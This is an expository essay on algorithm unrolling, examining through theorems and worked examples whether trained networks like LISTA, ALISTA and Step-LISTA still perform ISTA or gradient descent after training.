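# Do unrolled-optimization networks still run their source algorithm after training?

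## How an algorithm becomes a network, and what it would mean to still run it

Algorithm unrolling, or deep unfolding, builds a neural network out of an optimization algorithm. Such an algorithm repeats one calculation, starting each time from its last result, until the answer stops changing. To unroll it, an engineer fixes the number of repetitions in advance, writes each repetition as one layer, and trains some of the numbers inside the layers. *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) introduced the technique as a faster way to compute compact descriptions of images. Engineers have since used it for medical scans, image deblurring, speech separation and radio communication.

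Unrolled networks have a reputation for being interpretable because each one starts out as a procedure with a textbook description, its source algorithm. The weights of an ordinary neural network start out random, and after training nobody can simply read off from them what the network computes. Training an unrolled network changes the numbers in its procedure to lower some measure of error, which usually contains no term for staying close to the source algorithm. Whether the trained network still runs that algorithm could differ from one network to the next, and "still runs" needs a careful definition.

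### The Lasso and ISTA

An objective is a function that gives every candidate answer a number, with lower numbers for better answers. The objective behind the first unrolled network concerns sparse codes. Take an input x, such as the pixel values of an image patch, and a dictionary D, a matrix whose columns are building blocks for such inputs. A code z lists how much of each column to use, so that Dz is the reconstruction of x. The code is sparse if most of its entries are zero. The Lasso is the problem of finding the code that minimizes

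F(z) = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is half the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries, a penalty that drives small entries to exactly zero. F is the source objective, the function that the source algorithm minimizes.

ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, deals with the two terms in turn. The squared error is smooth, so it has a gradient, Dᵀ(Dz − x), which points in the direction of steepest increase. A gradient step moves z a short way in the opposite direction. The penalty has a kink at zero, where no gradient exists, and ISTA handles it by soft thresholding. The operation ST(v, t) pulls every entry of v towards zero by t, and sets an entry to zero if it lies within t of zero. With t = 0.1, an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.4, −0.5 becomes −0.4, and 0.05 becomes 0. One full iteration is

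z ← ST( z − (1/L) Dᵀ(Dz − x), λ/L )

where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, a measure of how sharply the squared error can curve, and 1/L is the step size.

A case with two dictionary columns is small enough to work by hand. Let the columns be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, 0) and the penalty λ = 0.1. The columns have an inner product of 0.6, so L is 1.6. At the zero code the gradient is (−1, −0.6), so the gradient step gives (0.625, 0.375). Soft thresholding by 0.1/1.6 = 0.0625 then gives (0.5625, 0.3125). At this new code the gradient is (−0.25, 0.05), so the next gradient step gives about (0.719, 0.281), and thresholding gives (0.656, 0.219).

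| Point | Code z | Source objective F(z) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.500 |
| After one ISTA step | (0.5625, 0.3125) | 0.150 |
| After two ISTA steps | (0.656, 0.219) | 0.125 |
| Lasso solution | (0.9, 0) | 0.095 |

The solution uses only the first column, which is identical to the input, and the penalty reduces its coefficient from 1 to 0.9. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (Ablin, Moreau and colleagues, 2019) proves the general version: when the input is a dictionary column of length one, and no column appears twice, the solution has coefficient 1 − λ on that column and zero on all others. At (0.9, 0), ISTA's gradient step leads to (0.9625, 0.0375), and thresholding returns it to (0.9, 0). A state that an iteration maps to itself is called a fixed point, and the fixed points of ISTA are exactly the solutions of the Lasso.

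F fell at both steps, and it could not have risen. As Ablin and colleagues set out, each ISTA step minimizes a simpler function that is never below F and equals F at the current code. The minimum of that function cannot exceed its value at the current code, so the new code cannot have a higher F than the old one. This holds for every input and dictionary, but it does not guarantee fast progress. In this tiny example, ISTA needs eight steps just to set the second coefficient to zero.

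### From iterations to layers

Multiplying out the update gives it a different look:

z ← ST( W₁x + W₂z, θ ), with W₁ = Dᵀ/L, W₂ = I − DᵀD/L and θ = λ/L

Here, as in a neural network layer, one matrix multiplies the input, another multiplies the previous state, and a simple non-linear function acts on each entry of the sum. In the example, W₁ has the rows (0.625, 0) and (0.375, 0.5), W₂ has the rows (0.375, −0.375) and (−0.375, 0.375), and θ is 0.0625. Because of the negative entries in W₂, a positive coefficient on one column pushes the other coefficient down. Gregor and LeCun call W₂ the mutual inhibition matrix. It lets one column account for the input while a similar column stays off, which a single layer acting on the input alone cannot generally do.

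Until training changes its parameters, a network of T such layers gives the same output as T steps of ISTA. In LISTA (learned ISTA), Gregor and LeCun let training set both matrices and the thresholds, with the same values in every layer; later versions give each layer its own. Once the problem is stated, the only number to choose in ISTA is the step size. In one of the experiments by Ablin and colleagues, inputs have 64 numbers and the dictionary has 256 columns. At those sizes, the two matrices of a LISTA layer in its original form have 81,920 entries.

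*Deep Unfolding*, a tutorial by Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (December 2025), sorts unrolled networks by how far their designs let training change the source algorithm. The most conservative designs train only the solver's settings, such as step sizes. Others also train the parameters of the objective, possibly to different values in each layer. LISTA is in this group because its matrices replace the dictionary. Less conservative designs use a small neural network to compute a correction to each step, or replace part or all of the step with a neural network. The tutorial compares one network of each sort on a single task, all with ten layers and the same source algorithm. The network that trained only the solver's settings had 30 trainable numbers, the one with correction networks had about three million, and the one with a neural network inside each step had about ten million.

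Ten or twenty trained layers can replace far more iterations because their task is easier. ISTA has to work for every possible input, and its step size is safe for the worst case. A trained network, as Gregor and LeCun point out, needs good codes only for inputs that resemble its training data. They also unrolled coordinate descent, which updates one entry of the code at a time, and the trained version reached the same error with a tenth of the computation. In the tutorial's comparison, where the task was to split a matrix into a simple part and a sparse part, the source algorithm needed more than 100,000 iterations to converge, while the networks had ten layers. These speed-ups don't show whether training found better settings for the same algorithm or a different calculation that suits the data.

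### Training towards answers, or towards a lower objective

Supervised training uses inputs paired with known answers and minimizes the distance between the network's output and the answer. Gregor and LeCun obtained their answers by running conventional coordinate descent on each training input. Unsupervised training minimizes the average value of the source objective F at the network's outputs, so it needs no answers. Supervised training has been the norm, used for 13 of the 15 earlier sparse-coding networks that Ablin and colleagues tabulate.

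The choice matters because a known answer need not minimize F. Suppose somebody made the input (1, 0) in the example by taking one unit of the first column. The true code is then (1, 0), and supervised training towards true codes pushes the network there. But F is 0.1 at the true code and 0.095 at the Lasso solution (0.9, 0), so a network that hit its training target would miss the minimum of F. Ablin and colleagues note that ISTA itself does not in general converge on the supervised problem, while it does on the unsupervised one.

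For unsupervised training, they prove that as the number of layers grows, the value of F at the output of the best such network approaches its minimum for almost every input that the training distribution covers. This follows because ISTA converges and its weights are among the options, so the best network does at least as well on average as ISTA. The result applies to the best possible weights, which a real training run may not find, and it covers only the final output, not how the layers reach it.

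Engineers still have a sound reason to prefer supervised training. As Shlezinger, Eldar and Boyd (2022) explain in *Model-Based Deep Learning*, the objective an algorithm minimizes is often a simplified stand-in for the measure by which people will judge the result. Someone who wants a sharp image, for example, doesn't care about minimizing the Lasso objective itself. A network that departs from that objective may well do its job better, but it loses the explanation that the algorithm provided.

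Where in the network the error is measured also matters. If the loss covers only the final output, the intermediate layers can hold anything that helps the last one. One can instead train the layers one after another, each to bring the estimate closer to the answer than the layers before it. Shlezinger and colleagues consider this closer to how a descent algorithm works, although the training loss is then the quantity that decreases from layer to layer, and in supervised training it differs from the source objective.

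### The claim of interpretability

Monga, Li and Eldar (2019) argue in *Algorithm Unrolling*, an early survey of the field, that iterative algorithms are interpretable because people derive them from a model of the problem, and that the layers of an unrolled network inherit this interpretability from the iterations. They write that the trained network "can be naturally interpreted as a parameter optimized algorithm". They rate interpretability as high for both iterative algorithms and unrolled networks in a table of techniques, and as low for generic deep networks. Later work adopted their argument.

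The survey measures speed, size and accuracy, but no measurement supports those ratings. One unrolled network for deblurring images took 1.47 seconds, compared with 1,463 for an iterative method, and had 23,000 parameters, compared with 12 million for a generic network. These figures would be the same if training had turned the layers into something that no longer resembled the deblurring algorithm. Monga and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that networks with separate parameters for each layer deviate slightly from the original algorithm and may lose some of its theoretical benefits, including convergence guarantees. They add that a growing number of networks are designed this way.

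Shlezinger and colleagues are more careful in their 2025 tutorial. They call a network fully interpretable when training has changed only the solver's settings, since every computation is then a known step of the algorithm. When training also changes the objective, they describe the interpretability as "structural here rather than global". Each layer still has the form of an optimization step, but different layers may serve different objectives, and the whole network amounts to "a sequence of optimization-inspired transformations". This weaker description applies to LISTA, the field's founding example. Even for networks with neural modules inside the steps, they say that what passes from layer to layer is still a progressively refined estimate of the answer.

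The evidence is again mostly an argument from how the networks are built, plus a table of verbal grades. The experiment on splitting matrices tracks the error of the networks' estimates layer by layer, which is also the error that training minimized. It does not track the source objective or run the networks past their tenth layer. One result even suggests a departure from the source algorithm. When the experimenters supplied a distorted version of the objective's parameters, the network that could learn its own objective clearly did best, because it did not follow the objective as given. The tutorial lists as an open problem how learning affects "monotonic descent, fixed-point behavior, and robustness to perturbations". These properties cover most of what "still running the algorithm" could mean. I read the claim as a well-founded description of how engineers build these networks, and as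 a hypothesis about the trained networks.

### Four tests

Four checks make the question measurable. One is the weight test, which a network passes if its trained weights match the source algorithm under some choice of the algorithm's settings. For a LISTA layer, this means that a single step size α gives W₁ = αDᵀ, W₂ = I − αDᵀD and θ = αλ. If a network passes, the theory of the algorithm covers it on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. If the penalty or the dictionary also counts as a setting, many more networks pass, but as solvers of a different Lasso problem. Passing doesn't guarantee good step sizes, since ISTA does not converge when the step is too long. The test doesn't apply where a neural network has replaced the step, because the source algorithm has no corresponding weights to compare.

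The descent test instead checks behaviour, by computing F after every layer to see whether it falls. It takes little computation and works for any architecture whose intermediate states are candidate answers. A pass shows that the layers make progress on the objective the algorithm minimizes. But many procedures other than ISTA also lower F, and a network can lower F at every layer and still stop well above the minimum. A failure is not conclusive either, because F can occasionally rise in some sound algorithms, such as the versions of ISTA with momentum.

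The solution test compares the network's output with the minimizer or fixed point that the source algorithm would reach if it ran to convergence. If the two agree on a wide range of inputs, a user can rely on the theoretical results about the solution. The test doesn't show how the network computes its answer, because a lookup table of stored solutions would also pass.

The continuation test runs the trained iteration for more steps than it had in training, or hands it to another solver, and checks whether it keeps approaching the same answer without getting worse at the task. Gregor and LeCun warned when they introduced LISTA that running it for longer is not guaranteed to reach the optimal code. The test suits networks that repeat one layer, especially deep equilibrium models, whose output is by definition a fixed point that a numerical solver has to find. If every layer has its own weights,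 there is no natural next layer, so the tester has to choose one, for instance by repeating the last. If a network passes, its accuracy does not depend on stopping at a particular step, but the state it settles into may still minimize some function other than F.

The tests are not wholly independent. Ablin and colleagues prove that, for a common form of LISTA layer, if the layer leaves the Lasso solution unchanged for every input (scaled to a standard size), then it must be an ISTA step with some step size. This is because, at a solution, the threshold must exactly cancel the gradient step on every column in use. One input constrains the weights only weakly, but all inputs together leave only the step size free.

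The tests can give opposite results on a narrow set of inputs, as the two-column example shows. Two layers of untouched ISTA pass the weight test by construction. They lower F at each layer, and adding more layers brings their output closer to the solution. But they fail the solution test, because their output is (0.656, 0.219) and the solution is (0.9, 0).

Suppose a single layer uses the same dictionary, but its step is lengthened from 0.625 to 2.25 and its threshold is raised from 0.0625 to 1.35. When the input is the first dictionary column, the gradient step moves the zero code to (2.25, 1.35) and thresholding gives (0.9, 0), the exact solution. When the input is the second column, the layer outputs (0, 0.9), which is also exact. On a data set of these two inputs, the layer therefore passes the descent test and the solution test. It fails the weight test, because a step of 2.25 with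 a penalty of 0.1 requires a threshold of 0.225. (If the penalty may vary, it passes as ISTA for a Lasso with penalty 0.6, whose solution for the first input is (0.4, 0).) It also fails the continuation test, because a second pass through the layer sends (0.9, 0) back to (0, 0), a third returns it to (0.9, 0), and further passes keep alternating between the two. When the input is the sum of the two columns, which is outside the data set, the layer outputs (2.25, 2.25), while the Lasso solution is (0.9375, 0.9375). F is 2.95 at that output, compared with 1.6 at the initial zero code.

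## Learned sparse coding: the best-studied case

LISTA has the most developed theory of any unrolled network, and its layers are simple enough to compare with ISTA number by number. Two theorems describe what its weights must become if the layers converge. They reach different conclusions because one assumes that the network approaches the true code behind each input, and the other that it approaches the Lasso solution.

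### The network with free matrices

Gregor and LeCun trained ISTA's two matrices, W₁ and W₂, and its thresholds without requiring W₂ to equal I − W₁D or W₁ to be a multiple of Dᵀ. Each entry of the code had its own threshold. The training target was the Lasso solution, so the error on new inputs measures how far the network's output is from that solution.

They measured this error on image patches of 10 by 10 pixels, with a penalty of 0.5 and dictionaries of 100 and 400 columns. For comparison, they ran FISTA, a version of ISTA that adds momentum and needs fewer iterations.

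| Squared error with a dictionary of | FISTA, one iteration | Trained encoder without W₂ | LISTA, one iteration | LISTA, three iterations | LISTA, seven iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 columns | 21 | 3.29 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 400 columns | 22 | 4.82 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 |

FISTA took 18 iterations to match a single iteration of LISTA with the smaller dictionary, and 35 with the larger one. The trained LISTA network gets close to the Lasso solution very quickly, but then improves slowly and stops short of it. With 400 columns, its error after seven iterations is still two thirds of its error after one, whereas FISTA's error goes to zero if it runs for long enough.

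Side experiments in the same paper hint at which parts of ISTA remain after training. When Gregor and LeCun also learned the shape of the non-linear function in the simpler encoder without W₂, the result was soft thresholding with slightly rounded corners. However, forcing about 80% of the entries in the mutual inhibition matrix W₂ to zero raised the error only from about 1.6 to about 2.0, even though a layer altered this way no longer takes a gradient step on the Lasso's squared error.

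In the trained version of coordinate descent, long networks that started from random weights did worse than the untrained algorithm. Starting from the algorithm's own matrices helped long networks considerably but seemed to make short ones worse. Good weights are apparently close to the source algorithm's for long runs but not for short ones. The later theory supports this.

### If the layers reach the true code

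Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, asked what the weights of a successful network have to look like. In their setting somebody has made each input from a sparse true code z*, so that x = Dz* without noise, and the network should recover z*. Every layer has its own W₁, W₂ and θ. Suppose that the output approaches z* as the number of layers grows, uniformly over all codes of bounded size with up to s non-zero entries (s being at least 2), and that the matrices W₂ stay bounded. Then their Theorem 1 proves that, from layer to layer,

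W₂ − (I − W₁D) → 0 and θ → 0

A dictionary with a single column, the number 1, shows why. The input x then equals the true code, and a layer computes ST(w₁x + w₂z, θ). If a late layer leaves the right answer unchanged when the true code is 1, then 1 = w₁ + w₂ − θ. If it also does so when the true code is 2, then 2 = 2w₁ + 2w₂ − θ. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives θ = 0, so w₂ = 1 − w₁. The threshold subtracts the same amount from large and small coefficients, while the weighted sum grows in proportion to the code, so no weights can compensate for a nonzero threshold at both sizes.

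The general proof also compares a code with its double. Melnyk and Neumayer's lecture notes, *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026), give a shorter version. Once the threshold is gone, the layer can keep the correct code z* only if (I − W₂ − W₁D)z* is zero. This must hold for every code with two non-zero entries, so the matrix I − W₂ − W₁D must itself be zero.

Substituting the limiting value of W₂ into the layer gives

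z ← ST( z + W₁(x − Dz), θ )

A late layer therefore still computes the part of the input that the current code fails to reconstruct, x − Dz, and uses it to correct the code, as ISTA does. But ISTA always uses W₁ = αDᵀ, while the theorem does not constrain W₁. For inputs of 64 numbers and a dictionary of 256 columns, the coupling determines 65,536 of the 81,920 matrix entries in a layer. The other 16,384 make up W₁, and they must also match the dictionary to pass the weight test.

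To check the theorem, Chen and colleagues trained a 16-layer LISTA network with free matrices. Each input had 250 measurements and each code had 500 unknowns. Each unknown had a 10% chance of being non-zero, and the non-zero values were drawn from a standard normal distribution. After training, they computed the size of W₂ − (I − W₁D) and the threshold in each layer, and both fell towards zero with depth. They then trained a second network with the coupling W₂ = I − W₁D built in. It matched the first network's final accuracy, and its intermediate layers were closer to the true code.

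They repeated the comparison on patches of natural images, whose codes are not exactly sparse, so the theorem's assumptions do not hold. The coupling did not hurt performance there either. With a fifth as many measurements as pixels, a coupled network that also exempted the largest coefficients from the threshold scored 28.25 decibels, compared with 28.17 for free-matrix LISTA and 27.18 for a generic neural network.

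Training the networks in stages probably contributed to this result. Layers were added one at a time, and each enlarged network was trained to output the true code, so every layer had served as the output layer at some point. Staged training pushes the estimates to converge from layer to layer, as the theorem assumes. A network trained all at once, with the error measured only at the end, would be pushed less strongly toward the pattern.

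### A path of Lasso problems

The thresholds fall to zero, whereas ISTA's threshold λ/L stays fixed. They differ because the Lasso solution is not the true code. In the two-column example, cutting the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the Lasso solution from (0.9, 0) to (0.99, 0), and it reaches the true code (1, 0) only in the limit as the penalty goes to zero. An ISTA threshold is the step size times the penalty, so unless the steps also shrink, a threshold that falls to zero corresponds to a penalty that falls to zero.

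Chen and colleagues describe the thresholds of a trained network as a path of Lasso penalties, one for each layer. ISTA converges faster with a larger penalty, but to a less accurate code. Starting with a large penalty and reducing it avoids this trade-off. Melnyk and Neumayer explain that conventional solvers often do this too, by solving the Lasso with one penalty, cutting the penalty to a tenth, and solving again from the previous answer. The network instead takes a single step at each penalty, without solving the Lasso for any of them. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues ran ISTA with a hand-designed schedule of falling thresholds. This avoided the trade-off, but the trained network converged much faster still, because its W₁ also changed from layer to layer.

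This complicates the descent test, because moving from the Lasso solution to the true code is progress on the task but raises F at the original penalty. A test that holds the penalty fixed will therefore record a failure. Letting the penalty fall along with the thresholds avoids this, but then the network as a whole doesn't lower any single function. LISTA trained towards true codes fits what Melnyk and Neumayer concede in their closing comparison of methods, that separate parameters for each update "lose the interpretability as actual optimization of a fixed loss". It doesn't fit the familiar claim that opens their chapter on unrolling, that a trained network can count as an algorithm with optimized parameters and so overcomes the lack of interpretability in conventional networks.

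### If the layers reach the Lasso solution

Ablin and colleagues analyse a network with the other destination. They start from layers that already have the coupling,

z ← ST( z − αWᵀ(Dz − x), βλ )

where training sets the matrix W and the numbers α and β in every layer. Their Theorem 4.4 makes two assumptions: the parameters settle down as the layers get deeper, and the output converges to the Lasso solution, uniformly over all inputs scaled to a standard size. It concludes that αW − βD goes to zero. In the limit αWᵀ equals βDᵀ, which turns the layer into an ISTA step of length β. A network that solves the Lasso in this sense ends in ISTA, with nothing left for training to choose but the step size.

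The proof first shows that if the parameters and outputs both converge, the limiting layer must map every Lasso solution to itself. It then proves that such a layer must be an ISTA step. The two-column dictionary example illustrates how the inputs determine the weights.

With λ = 0.1 and the input (1, 0), the Lasso solution is (0.9, 0) and Dz − x is (−0.1, 0). The first column of αW, written (a, b), holds the weights that control the first coefficient of the code. The layer adds 0.1a to that coefficient and then subtracts the threshold 0.1β, so the coefficient stays at 0.9 only if a = β.

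Now suppthe input is (1, e) for a small nonzero number e. The added component is perpendicular to the first dictionary column, so using more of that column would not help fit it, and it is too small to make the second column's coefficient nonzero. Ablin and colleagues prove that the solution remains (0.9, 0) as long as the absolute value of e is less than λ(1 − 0.6) = 0.04, where 0.6 is the inner product of the two columns. But Dz − x is now (−0.1, −e), so the layer adds 0.1a + be to the first coefficient before subtracting 0.1β. Since a = β, the coefficient stays at 0.9 only if be = 0, which requires b = 0. If b were 0.2 and e were 0.03, a single pass would move the coefficient to 0.906.

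So the first column of αW is (β, 0), or β times the first dictionary column. The same argument, applied to the input (0.6, 0.8) with small perpendicular changes, shows that the second column is β times (0.6, 0.8). The weights have to match the dictionary because certain small changes in the input leave the Lasso solution unchanged, and only weights in the direction of the dictionary column produce an output that those changes also leave unchanged.

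The two theorems thus reach different conclusions about nearly the same architecture. If the network converges to the true codes, the threshold goes to zero and W₁ need not resemble Dᵀ. In a network that converges to Lasso solutions, W₁ aligns with Dᵀ and the threshold approaches the step size times the penalty, as in ISTA.

To illustrate their theorem, Ablin and colleagues trained a 40-layer network on a small problem, with inputs of 10 numbers and a random dictionary of 20 columns. The penalty was 0.1 according to the main text and 0.05 according to the appendix. Training minimized the Lasso objective itself on 1,000 inputs. The distance between αW and βD shrank towards zero in the deep layers, although each layer had 202 trainable parameters and could have learned something else.

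This is the clearest case of a network still running its source algorithm after training, but it is a small one, and the plot does not show why the weights match ISTA's. The code is almost solved by layer 35, so a change to that layer hardly affects the loss. If layers like this started training with ISTA's weights, the weak gradients would have left them there. Plotting the weights before and after training would show whether training moved them to ISTA's values or they simply stayed there.

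### Training only the step sizes

If the late layers end up as ISTA steps, an engineer can impose that form on every layer and train only a step size for each. Ablin and colleagues call this network Step-LISTA. It passes the weight test in the strict sense by construction, because training changes only the step sizes, which are settings of the solver.

Better step sizes can make ISTA much faster, because its standard step, 1/L, is short enough to be safe for a code that uses every column. When a code uses only a few columns, the maximum curvature is lower, so longer steps are safe. In the two-column example, the safe step is 0.625 when both columns are in use and 1 when only the first is. Ablin and colleagues derive a formula for large random dictionaries. For a dictionary with four times as many columns as the input has numbers, it allows steps about 4.3 times the standard length when a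 code uses 5% of the columns, but only 1.5 times when it uses half of them. When they trained a 20-layer Step-LISTA network, the learned steps grew where the codes allowed longer ones.

### The same weights under two losses

The theorem for true codes leaves W₁ open, so a matrix other than Dᵀ might work better as W₁. In *ALISTA*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) found such a matrix without training. ALISTA (analytic LISTA) computes W from the dictionary alone and uses it in every layer. Training sets only a step size γ and a threshold θ per layer, 32 numbers in all for a 16-layer network.

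Each column of W must have an inner product of 1 with its own dictionary column. Subject to that, the procedure minimizes the sum of its squared inner products with the other dictionary columns. For the two-column dictionary, the columns of W are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and both unwanted inner products are zero. Here, if x = Dz*, then Wᵀx = z*, so a single step of length 1 from the zero code, with no threshold, gives the true code.

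With more dictionary columns than numbers in the input, no matrix can do this perfectly. An error in one coefficient then leaks into the others, and the threshold has to remove the leakage. The leakage is proportional to the remaining error, so the threshold can fall as the estimate improves. Liu and colleagues prove that with suitable thresholds of this kind, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer, provided the true codes are sparse enough. In a trained ALISTA network, they found that the ratio of threshold to step size followed the largest remaining error on the test set, as in their theorem. The trained values can therefore be explained in detail, though not by ISTA.

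On the problem with 250 measurements and 500 unknowns, ALISTA had the lowest error of all the networks without noise and clearly beat free-matrix LISTA. At three levels of noise, it performed about as well as the best networks with learned matrices. It trained in six minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for a network that learned its matrices.

The result reverses when the target is the Lasso solution. For the input (1, 0.02), the Lasso solution is (0.9, 0). An ALISTA layer with threshold 0.1γ keeps (0.9, 0) in place for the input (1, 0), but its first weight column is (1, −0.75), so the additional 0.02 shifts its output to (0.885, 0) without changing the Lasso solution. No choice of γ and θ makes the layer settle at (0.9, 0) for both inputs.

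Ablin and colleagues confirmed this by training several networks to minimize the Lasso objective and measuring that objective on 10,000 new inputs. Each input had 64 numbers, and each dictionary had 256 columns. One dictionary was random, and the other consisted of small images of handwritten digits, which make the problem harder because they resemble one another.

| Network | What training sets in each layer | Result on the Lasso objective |
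|---|---|---|
| ISTA | Nothing | Baseline |
| Step-LISTA | A step size | Best at a penalty of 0.8, on both dictionaries |
| LISTA with coupled weights | A matrix, a step size and a threshold | Best at a penalty of 0.1 |
| ALISTA | A step size and a threshold | Did not converge |

ALISTA's matrix is therefore as good as any learned one for recovering true codes but useless for solving the Lasso. The architecture and source algorithm are the same in both cases. Only the training loss differs, and it determines whether the dictionary's own weights are the right ones to keep.

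Every Step-LISTA network is also a LISTA network, so the best LISTA weights can't be worse than the best step sizes. Step-LISTA still did best in the comparison at the high penalty, which means that training failed to find LISTA weights that were at least as good. At the low penalty, the codes are less sparse and long steps are unsafe, so Step-LISTA loses its advantage. LISTA did best there with weights that are not ISTA steps, even though it was trained on the source objective. If its late layers behave as the theorem predicts, the gain must come from the early ones.

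### What the early layers do

Moreau and Bruna (2016) offer an explanation for that gain in *Understanding Trainable Sparse Coding via matrix factorization*. ISTA uses one step size for every direction, and it must be short enough for the direction in which the squared error curves most sharply. In the two-column example, the curvature is 1.6 when both coefficients rise together and 0.4 when one rises as the other falls. A step along these two axes can use the right length for each. But the soft threshold then also acts on the new axes, where the penalty is slightly wrong. The absolute values of the code (0.9, 0) add up to 0.9 on the original axes and 1.27 on the new ones.

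Working through the example with the input (1, 0) shows what this exchange is worth:

| Steps from the zero code | Code | F |
|---|---|---|
| One ISTA step | (0.5625, 0.3125) | 0.150 |
| Two ISTA steps | (0.656, 0.219) | 0.125 |
| One step on the new axes | (0.779, 0.133) | 0.107 |
| Two steps on the new axes | (0.779, 0.133) | 0.107 |
| One step on the new axes, then one ISTA step | (0.805, 0.070) | 0.101 |
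| Lasso solution | (0.9, 0) | 0.095 |

A single step on the new axes does better than two ISTA steps. Repeating that step doesn't help, because the first one already reaches the exact minimum of an objective with the wrong penalty, so any further progress requires going back to ISTA.

Moreau and Bruna derive this pattern for dictionaries in general. They approximate DᵀD by AᵀSA, where A changes the axes without changing lengths and S holds one curvature for each new axis. Their upper bound on the remaining error improves on ISTA's when

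‖R‖ + 2L_A/‖z* − z‖ ≤ ‖DᵀD‖/2

Here z* is the Lasso solution and R is the error of the approximation, AᵀSA − DᵀD. L_A measures how quickly the distortion of the penalty changes near the next code. The second term has the distance to the solution, ‖z* − z‖, in its denominator, so the condition allows a large distortion far from the solution. Close to the solution, this term grows unless L_A shrinks, which pushes the axes back to the original ones and the layer back to ISTA. As they point out, the argument does not guarantee a speed-up because it compares upper bounds.

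Moreau and Bruna's experiments agree with this explanation. Trained LISTA networks gained most of their advantage over standard ISTA in the first layers, then progressed at the same rate as ISTA. Moreau and Bruna also constructed dictionaries for which any helpful change of axes would badly distort the penalty, and LISTA had no advantage over ISTA on these. The speed-up therefore seems to depend on the dictionary allowing a helpful change of axes that doesn't badly distort the penalty.

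The example also shows why intermediate layers are hard to interpret. A LISTA network with free matrices can leave the first layer's output on the new axes and use the second layer's matrices to return to the original ones. The state between the layers would then be (0.645, 0.457), the coordinates of the improved code on the new axes. Treating these numbers as a code would give F = 0.180, worse than one ISTA step, and F would appear to fall to 0.101 after the next layer. The descent test is valid only if the states between layers are candidate answers, which free matrices do not guarantee. The coupling also fails in the second layer, because W₂ has to undo the change of axes as well.

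A network that departs from its source algorithm can also succeed where the algorithm fails. In *Maximal Sparsity with Deep Networks?*, Xin and colleagues (2016) studied networks unrolled from iterative hard thresholding, a relative of ISTA that sets small entries to zero and leaves large ones unchanged. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, that algorithm fails easily when the dictionary columns are highly correlated, because different sparse codes then produce almost the same input. Xin and colleagues argued that training can find a transformation of the dictionary that separates sparse codes better. They also found it useful to let the weights differ between layers. A network still running the original iteration would tend to fail on such dictionaries too, so success there is evidence that training has changed the calculation.

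### How far the theorems reach

Both coupling theorems assume that the network converges for every input in a large set. Training alone does not guarantee this, because it lowers the average error over a sample at a fixed depth. Chen and colleagues also prove that weights exist that shrink the error by a constant factor per layer, but Hoppe, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2023) caution in *Uncertainty Quantification for Learned ISTA* that training may not find these weights. In their view, the result supports the choice of architecture but does not validate the training.

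Even the existence result applies only to sparser codes than the experiments used. Liu and colleagues' version requires fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 non-zero entries, where μ is the largest unwanted inner product left after choosing the best W. With 250 measurements and 500 unknowns, μ is at least about 0.045 for any dictionary, so the guarantee covers at most 11 non-zero entries. The test codes had about 50, so the theorem does not explain why the networks recovered them well.

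The first theorem also applies only to noiseless inputs. With noisy inputs, the error levels off at a value that depends on the noise, so the argument that the threshold must go to zero no longer applies.

Inputs can differ from the training data in practice, and Liu and colleagues tested one such difference by altering the dictionary. They added random noise to its entries, which had a standard deviation of about 0.06. The noise had a standard deviation of up to about 0.02 in one test and 0.03 in another. FISTA, which can work with any dictionary, was unaffected. ALISTA and a network with one learned matrix did worse than FISTA, even though they had been trained with altered dictionaries. A variant that computed a new W for each altered dictionary stayed ahead of FISTA across the range of alterations used in its training.

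The most important limitation for networks in use is that the theorems describe what happens as the number of layers grows without bound, while LISTA networks usually have 10 to 20. Moreau and Bruna considered how many layers a network needs before it converges at ISTA's rate, and found that no general bound is available without an extra assumption about how sharply F curves near its minimum. In a ten-layer network, every layer may therefore be too early for these results to require its weights to resemble ISTA's.

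## Learned step sizes and learned message passing: training that finds a better-tuned version

If training can change only a network's step sizes, as in Step-LISTA, the network passes the weight test by construction. For unrolled gradient descent on a quadratic function, theory closely predicts the learned step sizes. Training can change far more in networks derived from another algorithm, approximate message passing, but under favourable conditions their trained parameters also end up close to their theoretical values.

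### Gradient descent with trained steps

Without the sparsity penalty, the Lasso objective is just a squared error, and gradient descent on it needs no thresholding. Let e be the difference between the current estimate and the solution. Up to a constant, the objective is

f(e) = ½ eᵀAe

where A is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues (DᵀD in the notation of the Lasso). Along each eigenvector of A, the error evolves independently of the other directions, and the eigenvalue λ is the curvature of f in that direction. A gradient step of length γ multiplies the error there by 1 − γλ, so T steps multiply it by

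(1 − γ₀λ)(1 − γ₁λ) ⋯ (1 − γ_{T−1}λ)

If all the steps have the same length, the best choice is 2/(λ_min + λ_max), a compromise between the flattest and the steepest direction.

Takabe and Wadayama (2020), in *Theoretical Interpretation of Learned Step Size in Deep-Unfolded Gradient Descent*, trained a separate step size for each of 25 layers on a problem with 300 unknowns. The error fell much faster than with the best constant step size. But the trained step sizes zig-zagged between larger and smaller values, a pattern that conventional theory did not explain.

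Their explanation treats the product above as a polynomial in λ. It equals 1 at λ = 0 and has a zero at 1/γ for each step size γ, so choosing the steps means choosing the zeros. Fast convergence requires the polynomial to stay small over the whole range of eigenvalues. Equal steps put all the zeros in the middle of the range and leave the polynomial large at both ends. Chebyshev polynomials, suitably scaled, have the smallest possible maximum over an interval, and their zeros give the step sizes

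γ_t = 1 / [ (λ_max + λ_min)/2 + (λ_max − λ_min)/2 · cos((2t + 1)π/2T) ], for t = 0, …, T − 1

Takabe and Wadayama call these Chebyshev steps and prove that no other choice of T steps gives a lower worst case over the interval. For T = 1, the formula reduces to the best constant step.

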